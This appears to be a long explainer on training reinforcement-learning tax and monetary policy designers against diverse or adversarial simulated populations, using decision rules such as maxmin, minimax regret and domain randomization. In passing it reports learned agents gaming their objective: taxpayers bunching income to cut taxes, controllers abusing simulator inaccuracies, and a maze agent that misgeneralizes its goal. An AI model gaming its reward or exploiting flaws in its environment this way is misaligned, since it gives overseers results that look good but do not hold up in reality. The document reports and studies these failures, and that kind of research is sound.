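# Training policy designers against diverse or adversarial populations of behavioural models

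## Policy designers trained in simulation, and why their policies can fail on real people

A policy designer is an algorithm that searches for a tax schedule, an interest-rate rule or another institution by trying many versions on simulated people and keeping what works. Each member of this simulated population is a program that follows a behavioural model, a rule that determines how it responds to any given policy. Economists have run simulated economies for decades, but they usually wrote the behavioural rules by hand. Since about 2020, some researchers have used reinforcement learning to find both the rules and the policy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards.

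A computer can try a million income taxes on simulated people, which no government can do with its citizens. But a policy designer trained this way finds the best policy for the simulated population, and that policy may do badly if real people want other things, make more mistakes or have options that the programmers left out. Researchers have responded by training designers against many kinds of simulated people, or against the worst plausible kind.

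### How the AI Economist learns an income tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known policy designer, which sets taxes in a small video-game economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action requires labour. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the designer sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the revenue is split equally among all agents.

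Each agent tries to maximize its utility, a number that stands for how well off it is:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the agent's stock of coins, L is the labour it has done so far, and η (a positive number) controls how quickly an extra coin loses value as the agent gets richer.

The designer maximizes social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues define in two ways. The first is productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the sum of all incomes, and equality is a rescaled Gini index that runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all agents own the same amount. The second is a sum of the agents' utilities that gives poorer agents more weight.

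This makes the learning problem a nested one. On the inner level the agents learn to earn under whatever tax they face. On the outer level the designer learns to tax, given what the agents do. Neither can simply go first, because a new tax changes which behaviour pays, and clumsy agents give the designer misleading evidence about taxes. Zheng and colleagues therefore stagger the training:

1. The agents learn to gather, trade and build without taxes, while labour costs rise gradually from a low level.
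2. Taxes come in gradually, at highly random rates. The agents can see the current rates, so they learn how to respond to a wide range of schedules.
3. After roughly 30 million steps the designer's choices become less random, and it starts to favour the rates that raised welfare.
4. Agents and designer go on adapting to each other, for up to a billion steps in all.

The order of training matters because agents that face heavy taxes before they know how to earn may learn to do nothing. When the researchers let the designer start too early, welfare did not improve.

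They first checked the method in a much simpler economy, where 100 agents each choose only how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived a formula for the optimal tax in such an economy, and the designer arrived at nearly the same tax schedule. In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the designer beat Saez's formula by 8% on the weighted sum of utilities and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

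Part of the reason is that Saez's formula treats each person's response to a tax as independent of everyone else's. In the game, a higher rate on the top earner's bracket also hurts the poorest agents, who never reach that bracket, because the top earner buys less wood and stone from them. The formula's input is the elasticity of income, which measures how strongly income reacts to tax rates. A standard regression on data from the game estimated it at about 0.87, but the formula gave the best welfare with a value of about 3.

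Without being programmed to, high-earning agents also learned to lower their total tax by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. This works only when a higher bracket has a lower rate than the one beneath it, as in the designer's schedule, which taxed middle incomes hardest. The behaviour did not appear under a schedule modelled on the progressive US federal tax. The designer's taxes still performed better, even with this gaming.

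### Leaders, followers and two kinds of regret

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game. The leader commits to a policy, and the followers observe it before they act. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes taxation in this way. A policymaker sets a tax to maximize social welfare, and taxpayers then decide whether to work and what to report. A good leader judges a policy by social welfare after people have responded to it.

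How they respond is the job of the behavioural model, and the simplest candidate is the best response: the action that gives an agent the highest utility, given the policy and what everyone else does. People are rarely so exact. In a noisy response, which economists call a quantal response after work by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995, better actions are merely more likely. In its usual form, the probability of an action a is

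P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(b))

where the sum runs over every available action b, and λ measures precision. Suppose that building a house gives an agent a utility of 10 and resting gives 9. With λ = 0 the agent tosses a coin. With λ = 1 it builds 73% of the time, and with λ = 5 more than 99% of the time. As λ grows without limit, the noisy response turns into the best response.

Agents who trade with one another have to be studied together, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent would gain by being the only one to change. The same tax can allow several equilibria, some much better for society than others, and the designer cannot choose which one people settle into.

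This literature uses the word "regret" in two senses, each applying to a different party. Agent regret is what an agent could gain by changing its behaviour while the policy and the other agents' behaviour stay the same. The agent that rests in the example has a regret of 1. Agents are in equilibrium when they all have zero regret, and in near-equilibrium when none has a regret above a small allowance ε, so ε measures how irrational the agents are allowed to be.

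Policy regret belongs to the designer. It is the welfare that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the behavioural model that turns out to be true. If W(p, m) is the welfare from policy p when people follow model m, then

policy regret of p under m = (the highest W(q, m) over all policies q) − W(p, m)

If a tax yields a welfare of 90 among people for whom another tax would have yielded 100, its policy regret is 10. This can happen even when those people are all perfectly rational and have no agent regret, because the designer prepared for different people.

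### Lucas's critique, and how much of it learning agents answer

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised the standard way of testing policies on models. Economists estimated from past data how people behave, then held those estimates fixed while they simulated a new policy. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed pattern that unemployment is low and output high when inflation is high. Lucas showed that this pattern can arise even if a government cannot gain jobs by accepting permanently higher inflation. Suppose that sellers see the price of their own product but cannot tell at once whether a rise reflects real demand or general inflation. They produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, so output climbs with inflation in the data. If the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and the extra output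 disappears. The estimated curve described how people behaved under the old policy. Lucas concluded that any change of policy will systematically alter the relationships in such a model, and that a good record of short-term forecasts is no evidence to the contrary.

A designer that tested its taxes on agents with fixed habits would be open to the Lucas critique. The agents in the AI Economist instead see the tax rates and have trained under thousands of schedules, so they adapt their behaviour to each new tax, including by income bunching. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues state that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique".

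Learning agents remove the assumption that behaviour stays the same when policy changes, which was Lucas's main target, but they still assume that everything beneath behaviour stays the same. In Gather-Trade-Build, all agents share one utility function and the same labour costs, and they differ mainly in skill and where they start. Skill never changes during a run, so no tax can discourage anyone from learning a trade. Agents can shift income between years but cannot hide it, so no tax, however high, produces evasion. If a tax leads real people to acquire new options, wants or beliefs, it sets off a structural response, meaning a change caused by the policy that lies outside the modelled family of behaviour. More training does not help, because it only makes agents better at the game as modelled.

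Zheng and colleagues also consider only rational agents. They justify this for taxation by arguing that the stakes are high and people face the decision repeatedly. That argument is more convincing for a firm with an accountant than for a household that has never worked out its marginal tax rate. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of machine learning for designing social and economic rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that human decisions can be noisy and idiosyncratic. They add that people often think only a step or two ahead when the optimal choice requires reasoning about everyone else's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues warn that policies tuned to rational agents can fail even when people are only slightly irrational.

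### Where the field stood in 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the work that followed the AI Economist. The clearest progress is in scale. TaxAI, a simulator calibrated to US data, went from ten agents to ten thousand households, which also found ways to avoid tax. A later leader-follower method, tested in the same simulator with 1,000 followers, reports a four-fold gain in output per head over Saez's formula and a nineteen-fold gain over the 2022 US federal schedule. No tax reform multiplies a country's income by anything like that, so gains this large reflect how the simulator works. Other researchers have begun to use language models as the simulated population, as in *LLM Economist* (2025).

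The other main application is setting interest rates. Rawat describes a rule that Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Taenzer trained on a model of the US economy from 1987 to 2007. It cut the central bank's loss, a penalty for missing its targets, by more than 35% compared with common rules. More sophisticated learning methods do not reliably perform better, however. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2025) compared nine methods on Federal Reserve data, and the best was among the simplest, storing its estimates in a table rather than using a neural network. The paper also cautions that success in a simulator fitted to data need not carry over to real policymaking.

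Rawat calls the AI Economist "suggestive rather than decisive", because its ranking of taxes depends on how welfare is defined and assumes that people don't respond in ways the simulator leaves out. He also worries that, in most of the field, researchers who report that training has converged generally mean that the policy stopped changing, and have no proof that the agents reached an equilibrium. If the agents did not, the designer has fitted its policy to half-trained agents that resemble neither rational people nor real ones.

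### The gap that roboticists met first

Robotics has faced a version of this problem for years. Training on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers train controllers in simulation and then transfer them to real robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a given controller does in each. The reality gap never closes completely, but it doesn't have to if the controller can cope with the differences. A small performance gap doesn't show that a controller is good, because a controller that fails equally in both worlds has no gap at all. A policy designer should therefore be judged by the welfare of real people under its policies.

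Trained controllers exploit a simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a controller can score very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies". They count simulated humans among the sources of the problem, because programmers usually give them only a few preset movements and reactions. A tax designer can exploit the same kind of error. If no simulated agent can hide income, the designer isn't penalized for rates that would lead real people to hide it, and a thorough search will find those rates.

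Roboticists have three remedies that policy designers can borrow:

- **Randomize.** In domain randomization, the engineer draws the simulator's parameters afresh in every training episode (friction, mass, delays) and trains for the best average result. Robot hands, four-legged robots and champion-level racing drones have all learned this way. For a tax designer the parameters would be features of people, such as η or the precision λ.
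- **Use several models.** An ensemble is a finite list of models that differ in structure. A policy designer might try each tax on exact optimizers, on noisy choosers and on people who follow a habit, and use all the results to choose.
- **Train against an adversary.** Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained a second program to push the robot off balance while the first learned to stay upright. The economic counterpart is an adversarial population, simulated agents trained partly or wholly to make the designer's policy do badly.

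Randomization is the most popular of these, and its weakness in physical simulation also applies to behavioural models. *World Models* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, notes that randomization varies the parameters of a physics engine but leaves its structural assumptions fixed, and those may be wrong. If the engine treats every object as rigid, varying the friction parameter will never produce a soft one. Similarly, a simulated population will contain no tax evaders, whatever the value of η.

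Moving from simulation to the real world is also harder in economic policy than in robotics, for two reasons. First, roboticists can test on the real machine, correct the simulator and train again, whereas governments have few chances to experiment on taxpayers and face ethical objections when they do. Second, people change their behaviour in response to policy, as Lucas pointed out, but a floor stays the same however a robot learns to walk on it. A designer must therefore commit to a policy while several accounts of human behaviour remain possible, and a tax that works well under one account may work poorly under another.

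## Three rules for choosing one policy when the right model is unknown

Suppose that a government wants to raise as much revenue as it can from a flat income tax, and its advisers disagree about how people will respond. Without the tax, total income would be 1. At a tax rate t, people keep a share 1−t of what they earn, and total income shrinks to (1−t)^e, where e is the elasticity of income. Revenue is the tax rate times income:

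R(t, e) = t(1−t)^e

Some advisers believe that the elasticity e is 0.25 and others that it is 1. A tax rate of 0.50 would shrink income by 16% if e is 0.25 and by half if e is 1. Setting the derivative of R to zero shows that revenue peaks at t = 1/(1+e). The first group therefore recommends a rate of 0.80, which would raise 0.535 if e is 0.25, and the second recommends 0.50, which would raise 0.25 if e is 1.

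More data may not settle which model is right. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes problems of partial identification, in which the data and defensible assumptions narrow the answer only to a range, however large the sample. Manski complains that economists tend to choose one theory anyway and report exact predictions, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". The economist Thomas Sargent described a related problem in an interview with Evans and Honkapohja. A government's model can be right about everything that happens often under its present policy but wrong about a policy it has never tried. The government then can't discover the mistake from data on the present policy, no matter how much it collects.

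So the government has to choose one tax while both elasticities are still in its uncertainty set, the collection of behavioural models against which the policy must perform. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and each main way of training a policy designer follows one of them.

### Averaging, maxmin and minimax regret

As before, W(p, m) is the welfare from policy p when people follow model m. In the tax example, welfare is revenue. M is the uncertainty set, which here contains two models.

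Bayesian averaging gives each model a probability π(m), and chooses the policy with the highest expected welfare:

maximize over p: Σ π(m)·W(p, m)

The list of probabilities is called a prior. If the government gives the two elasticities equal probability, it sets a tax of about 0.68. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the rule its classic defence in 1954. He showed that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of consistency acts as if they had a prior and maximized expected utility.

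Maxmin does without probabilities. It finds the worst model for each policy, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

maximize over p: the lowest W(p, m) over all m in M

Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, traces the maxmin rule to Abraham Wald, who recommended it in 1950 for decisions in which a prior does not exist or is unknown. (Writers who measure losses rather than welfare call it minimax.) In the example, maxmin gives a tax of 0.50. Since 1−t is less than 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so at every tax rate the government collects less if e is 1 than if e is 0.25. The worst case is therefore always e = 1, and maxmin chooses the best tax for that population, the most elastic one. If e turns out to be 0.25, the government collects 0.420 of a possible 0.535, a loss of more than a fifth.

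Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest policy regret, its shortfall from the best policy for the true model, is smallest:

minimize over p: the highest policy regret of p under m, over all m in M

This rule also comes from Savage, who proposed it in 1951 because he thought Wald's rule was too pessimistic. Savage's rule gives a tax rate of about 0.67. At that rate, the government loses 0.028 compared with the best tax for whichever elasticity is right. Any other rate would lose more under one of the elasticities.

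| Rule | Tax rate | Revenue if e = 0.25 | Revenue if e = 1 | Largest policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | 0.68 | 0.511 | 0.218 | 0.032 |
| Minimax regret | 0.67 | 0.507 | 0.222 | 0.028 |
| Maxmin | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.250 | 0.115 |
| Assume e = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.090 |

Averaging and minimax regret lead to nearly the same policy here, so the choice between them matters little to a government that rejects maxmin. Maxmin has a higher maximum regret than even trusting the low elasticity and ignoring the other.

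Maxmin and minimax regret choose different policies in the tax example because the best achievable revenue depends on the elasticity. Barlevy describes a problem in which the two rules agree. A hiker lost in a forest knows that a straight road is exactly one mile away, but not in which direction. Richard Bellman suggested choosing the path whose longest possible walk is shortest. Walking a mile in any direction and then following the circle around the starting point could take 7.28 miles, while the best path never takes more than about 6.40. Minimax regret selects the same path, because a hiker who knew the direction would walk exactly one mile wherever the road was. In the tax example, the government can raise at most 0.535 from one population but only 0.25 from the other. Maxmin protects the smaller sum, while minimax regret also takes into account the larger possible loss from the first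 population.

### Between the average and the worst case

A government may have some idea of the probabilities without trusting any exact numbers. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that uses a whole set of priors, Π:

maximize over p: the lowest value of Σ π(m)·W(p, m) over all π in Π

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains how this rule includes the others as special cases. If Π contains a single prior, the rule is Bayesian averaging. If Π contains every possible prior, including those that put all probability on one model, it is Wald's maxmin. Minimax regret belongs to a similar family of rules, which also reduces to Bayesian averaging when there is a single prior, because the best achievable welfare doesn't depend on the policy the government chooses.

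Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average welfare over the worst fraction α of cases, so it also lies between the ordinary average, at α = 1, and the worst case, which it approaches as α shrinks. Suppose the government gives the two elasticities equal weight and sets α = 0.75. The elastic population always brings in less revenue, so the worst 75% of cases consists of its full 50% and 25% from the other population. Their weights become two thirds and one third, and the best tax is about 0.62. Once α is one half or less, only the elastic population counts and the best tax is again 0.50. CVaR is a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule in which Π contains every prior that gives no model more than 1/α times its original probability. It therefore reduces the effect of the original prior but still needs one.

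### Priors, worst cases and menus

Averaging requires someone to supply a prior, and the answer can depend heavily on it. A government that gives the low elasticity a probability of 10% sets a tax of about 0.53, while one that gives it 90% sets 0.78. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) argues against averaging because the prior is subjective and a false one can lead to poor results.

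If the models are weighted equally, the chosen policy depends on how the list of models was drawn up. Suppose two programmers each contribute a slightly different version of the elastic population. With equal weights over the three models, that population now gets two thirds of the total, and the tax falls from 0.68 to about 0.62, although nobody has learned anything about taxpayers. The tax chosen by maxmin or minimax regret would hardly change. Barlevy makes a similar point about the hiker. Even assuming that the road is equally likely to lie in any direction requires a belief about how people turn in their sleep.

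Maxmin avoids this difficulty by ignoring nearly everything the government knows. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are now and how many of them prefer a proposed policy, but not by how much. In the worst case, supporters gain almost nothing and opponents lose everything, so maxmin keeps the status quo even if 99% vote for change. With utility measured from 0 to 1, minimax regret instead adopts the proposal if the share of supporters exceeds average utility under the status quo, so a simple majority is enough when that average is 0.5.

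The same indifference makes the choice depend heavily on the edge of the uncertainty set. Suppose we add a population with an elasticity of 3, about the value that worked best for Saez's formula in Gather-Trade-Build. Maxmin then halves the tax to 0.25, which would raise only 0.233 if e is really 0.25. Minimax regret lowers the tax only from 0.67 to 0.59, because even the best tax for the very elastic population would raise just 0.105 from it, so the wrong tax loses little revenue there.

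Maxmin does even worse if the extra model is a population that stops work under any tax, so that every positive rate raises nothing. The worst case of every rate is then zero revenue, and maxmin ranks all rates equally. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* reports that this happens often in treatment choice, where every policy can be a maxmin policy. The extra model does not affect minimax regret, because every rate raises the same amount under it and so has zero regret.

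Barlevy quotes a common complaint from the economist Lars Svensson that maxmin lets very unlikely models dominate the decision. Barlevy replies that a policymaker who has no probabilities cannot call a model unlikely. He adds that a policy that is best in the worst case is usually close to best in similar cases too. The reply works for the hiker, who has no idea where the road is, but it is less convincing for a tax authority, which would have to ignore decades of estimates of how people respond.

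Minimax regret has a subtler problem. It compares each policy with the best one available, so adding a policy that the government would reject can change its choice between the others. Suppose parliament allows only two rates, 0.60 and 0.73. The largest regret is 0.049 for 0.60, which occurs if e is 0.25, and 0.043 for 0.73, which occurs if e is 1. The government therefore chooses 0.73. Now suppose parliament also permits 0.50. The government rejects this rate, because its regret is 0.106 if e is 0.25. But 0.50 is the best rate if e is 1, so adding it raises the largest regret of 0.73 to 0.053. The largest regret of 0.60 is still 0.049, so the government switches to 0.60. Under averaging or maxmin, adding an option that is then rejected never changes the choice.

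In practice, the menu of policies is often a modelling decision. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) measures regret against the best policy within a class chosen by the researcher. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares candidate climate policies, each optimal for one state of the world. It averages over parameters within each type of climate-economy model, then applies minimax regret across the types. If the tax authority likewise considered only rates that are optimal for one of its populations, its menu would contain only 0.50 and 0.80, and minimax regret would choose 0.80. It could choose 0.67 only if the menu included compromises that are optimal for neither population. A designer that searches over every possible rate avoids this problem, though giving it more tax brackets could still change its benchmark.

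Despite these problems, minimax regret has been the usual criterion in the theory of policy choice since Manski took it up in 2004, according to the review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026). The review also points out that a regret figure has no immediate concrete meaning. Theorists usually can't calculate the largest regret exactly, so they derive upper and lower bounds.

### Sims's objections to maxmin, and the replies

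Around 2000, several macroeconomists, including Sargent and his co-author Lars Hansen, began applying maxmin to interest rates, using methods engineers had developed for controlling machines under uncertainty. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Christopher Sims objected to both the rule and the uncertainties its users had chosen to study.

Sims objects that maxmin violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, a policymaker who doesn't know whether an event will occur should prefer a policy that is better than another if it occurs and no worse if it doesn't. Maxmin violates this in the example of the population that stops work. All taxes do equally badly if that happens, so the possibility shouldn't change how they rank, but under maxmin it makes them all tie. Sims adds that a person who applies maxmin afresh to each new set of choices may behave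 in ways that fit no single prior. Such a person can accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims considers such shortcuts excusable in someone buying a washing machine, but he expects a central bank to take fewer of them.

Barlevy does see a use for maxmin as a way of discovering priors. Policymakers can work out which beliefs would justify the maxmin policy, and discard the policy if the beliefs make no sense. In the tax example, the maxmin rate of 0.50 is optimal only for a government that is certain that e is 1, which is hard to defend when the advisers disagree. The minimax-regret rate of 0.67 is optimal for a government that gives e = 0.25 a probability of 47%, which is a sensible belief. This check isn't always possible. Barlevy notes that no beliefs about the direction of the road would make the hiker's maxmin path the shortest on average.

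*“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) describes a decision maker who keeps a set of models and refuses to assign probabilities to them, but chooses the same policy as a Bayesian who believes one pessimistically distorted model. In the interview with Evans and Honkapohja, Sargent said that this Bayesian interpretation works only after the fact. Beforehand, the set of possible errors is too large, and the decision maker "will not or cannot tell you a prior over that set". He thought that Sims's real reason for staying with Bayesian methods was that they make analysis easier. He also recalled that some of Sims's own work in the 1970s resembled maxmin.

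Barlevy collects other replies. The economist Menahem Yaari showed that people who maximize expected utility are also open to some kinds of Dutch book. In experiments that follow a proposal by Daniel Ellsberg, many people prefer a lottery with known odds to one with unknown odds, in a pattern that no prior can explain. Manski wrote in 2000 that the appeal of maxmin is "a personal rather than normative matter". Barlevy largely agrees, and adds that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms show only that a maxmin decision maker can be consistent, not that anybody should be one. This is a reasonable defence of a person who chooses a lottery ticket, but a weaker one for a tax authority, because its preferences affect other people.

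Sims's other objection concerns what goes into the uncertainty set. The interest-rate studies he examined carefully treated uncertainty about a model's coefficients but assumed away much larger doubts. Economists did not know whether steady inflation changes output in the long run, or how easily a central bank could lose control of prices in a deflation. All three applied studies used approximations that ignored the limit on how far interest rates can fall below zero. The Federal Reserve cut its rate to nearly zero seven years later. Sims feared that talk of robustness would lead policymakers to pay less attention to doubts that are controversial or awkward to model.

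Hansen and Sargent have responded mainly by explaining which errors belong in the set. Sargent told Evans and Honkapohja that he and Hansen guard only against models that are hard to distinguish from the nominal model, the one a policymaker with no doubts would use. Instead of guarding against easily detected errors, a policymaker can soon learn about them from the data. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) uses the probability of confusing two models to decide how much robustness is plausible. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) separates doubts about the prior from doubts about each model. In the tax example, the government might be unsure how much weight to give each elasticity, or it might suspect that income doesn't follow the formula (1−t)^e at all.

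These replies make the set less arbitrary, but they don't add the missing mechanisms. A set of models statistically close to the nominal model, usually as measured by entropy, can still omit the possibility that matters most. Averaging and minimax regret also fail to account for a response, such as hiding income, that is missing from the set.

### From decision rules to training methods

A training method has to decide which scenarios the learner will practise on, and Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that this is the same problem as choosing a decision rule:

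- **Domain randomization** is Bayesian averaging, with the distribution of scenarios as the prior. With a uniform distribution it follows what Pierre-Simon Laplace called the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another.
- **An ordinary adversary** earns a reward for making the learner do badly, which leads to maxmin.
- **Regret-based scenario selection** looks for the scenarios in which the learner falls furthest short of what is possible, which leads to minimax regret.

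In the tax example, the designer always maximizes average revenue over its training episodes. The methods differ only in how often it trains on each population, and the decision rule determines who chooses those frequencies. Under randomization with equal weights, half of the episodes use the population with an elasticity of 0.25. An ordinary adversary never uses that population, because the more elastic one always brings in less revenue. A regret-seeking adversary uses it in 47% of episodes once training has settled, and the designer that does best on that mixture sets a tax of 0.67.

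Dennis and colleagues developed their regret-based method, PAIRED, because the other two had failed to teach agents to navigate mazes. Randomly placed blocks almost never form a real maze. An ordinary adversary walls off the goal because that is the surest way to lower the learner's score, but the learner gains nothing from practising on an impossible maze. A policy designer would likewise learn nothing from the population that stops work under any tax.

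PAIRED trains three programs together. Applied to the tax example, it would work like this:

1. An adversary chooses a simulated population, in this case a value of e.
2. The protagonist, which is the policy designer in training, sets a tax without knowing e.
3. The antagonist, a rival designer allied with the adversary, sets its own tax for the same population.
4. The antagonist's revenue minus the protagonist's serves as an estimate of regret.
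5. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If the adversary chooses a population that stops work, both designers raise no revenue and the adversary gets no reward. It gets more reward from populations that the antagonist can tax well but the protagonist cannot. In mazes, this leads to progressively harder lessons. Quick solutions earn more reward, so the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, and it has to choose harder mazes as the protagonist improves.

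Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three programs reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly play their best response, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy. They acknowledge that such training may never converge, but it still outperformed the alternatives in their experiments. On a hand-built labyrinth that was new to all the agents, those trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the ordinary adversary and none for randomization. On a harder maze, PAIRED succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. All three methods did well on a simple test with a few scattered blocks, so the choice of method mattered most on tests that did not resemble a random draw.

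Averaging can also hide failures in rare cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese scores almost perfectly on average. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough compared with the learner's margin of error, such a mouse can count as nearly optimal under averaging even though it fails in those mazes. An adversary that chooses mazes to maximize regret would put the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learned to follow it. In their experiments, regret-based methods resisted the mistake better than randomization, although they didn't always find a minimax-regret policy.

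A tax designer could make the same kind of mistake. If only one training episode in a hundred has an elasticity of 1, averaging gives a tax just under 0.80, and the government forgoes more than a third of the possible revenue if the real population turns out to have that elasticity. Giving that population so little weight is right if the 1% is a sound estimate of its probability, but a mistake if the 1% merely reflects how a programmer set up the simulator.

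Regret is harder to measure in a realistic economy than in this example, where a formula gives the best tax for each population. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) notes that finding the best policy for every scenario is intractable, so all these methods rely on approximations. Many later methods don't use an adversary to build scenarios from scratch. *TRACED* (2025) describes two of them. Robust prioritized level replay draws scenarios at random but trains the learner only on those with high estimated regret, and ACCEL also makes small changes to those scenarios to create new ones. Estimating regret is especially compute-intensive for a policy designer, because a rival policy can be evaluated only after the simulated people have learned to respond to it. If the rival is badly trained, the estimated regret will be too low, and the designer will look more robust than it is.

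Even perfect estimates would leave another problem, which *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls regret stagnation. In the paper's example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the learner but have the goal at opposite ends. The learner can only guess, so its regret in these mazes stays high. Because the adversary selects mazes where regret is high, it keeps choosing these two and stops offering ordinary mazes that the learner could still master.

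The unknown elasticity poses the same problem as the T-maze, because the government must set its tax before it finds out which population it faces. This does no harm on its own, since 0.67 is still the best that minimax regret can do. Suppose, though, that a designer sets taxes for several countries and can tell from the data how most of them will respond. The adversary would keep choosing the one country whose elasticity nobody can determine, and the designer might never learn good taxes for the rest. Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, holds the learner's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise in the highest-regret scenarios, then starts a new game on the remaining scenarios. It repeats this until it has covered them all, or as many as computing time allows. They prove that each round preserves the original limit on regret and never increases the largest regret among the remaining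 scenarios.

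## Randomizing the preferences and rationality of simulated agents

Domain randomization is the easiest robust training method to add to a policy designer because only the simulated people change between episodes. Roboticists developed it for machines that worked in simulation but failed in the real world.

### From random colours to a robot hand

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) made the method popular with *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, in which they trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They covered everything in the simulated images in random colours, gradients and checker patterns, and varied the lights, the camera position and the number of stray objects, rather than making the images realistic. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world might look to the network like "just another variation". The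 network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter. Its error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

OpenAI applied the idea to movement by training a robot hand to turn a block, with ranges for friction, mass and other physical properties that its engineers had tuned by hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the tuning no longer worked well after the hardware changed. The old controller's average number of successful turns in a row fell from 18.8 to 4.0, out of a maximum of 50.

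Automatic domain randomization replaced the hand-tuned ranges. Training starts in a single simulated world that matches measurements of the robot. From time to time the program sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the controller there. The range widens if the controller does well and shrinks if it does badly.

| Ranges used in training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot |
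|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Each controller had only ten robot trials, but the differences are large. The controller with hand-tuned ranges did about as well in simulation as the others, so its simulation score did not predict its failure on the robot.

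The same method trained the hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the hand succeeded in 60% of attempts on cubes that needed 15 face rotations and 20% on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

### What to draw for a simulated person

Let ξ be a list of parameters that describes a simulated population, m_ξ the behavioural model with those parameters, and π the distribution from which the programmer draws them. The designer then solves

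maximize over p: E[W(p, m_ξ)], with ξ drawn from π

where E is the average over draws. This is Bayesian averaging with π as the prior.

For a robot, ξ contains friction and mass. For an economy, it could contain the traits that differ across households in *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024): their skill at each firm, how quickly extra consumption loses value, how much they dislike work, how much they value savings and how heavily they discount the future. To account for uncertainty about people's rationality, training would also randomize the precision λ of their choices and some of their beliefs, such as whether they expect a tax rise to last.

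Some of these parameters matter much more than others. Take a household that works h hours at a fixed wage, pays a flat tax t and spends the rest. Leaving out savings, the utility function that Dwarakanath and colleagues use becomes

u = c^(1−η) / (1−η) − νh²

where c is consumption, ν measures the dislike of work and η is the curvature from the AI Economist's utility function. Economists also call η risk aversion, because people who value each extra coin less turn down gambles that are fair on average. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero shows that the best number of hours is proportional to (1−t)^((1−η)/(1+η)). The elasticity of income is therefore

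e = (1−η) / (1+η)

The elasticity is 1 when η = 0 and 0.25 when η = 0.6, so drawing η between 0 and 0.6 covers the range between the two groups of advisers' elasticities in the earlier tax example. At η = 1, hours don't respond to the tax. Above 1, the household works more as the tax rises, to make up the lost income, so a designer that maximizes only revenue would set the tax rate near 100%.

The dislike of work, ν, does not appear in the elasticity. It changes hours by the same proportion at every tax rate, so it doesn't affect which rate raises the most revenue. A programmer could draw ν from an enormous range and get populations that look very different but all call for the same tax. Counting the randomized parameters therefore says little about how robust a designer is. What counts is whether the draws change which policy is best. (How wide the ranges should be is a separate problem.)

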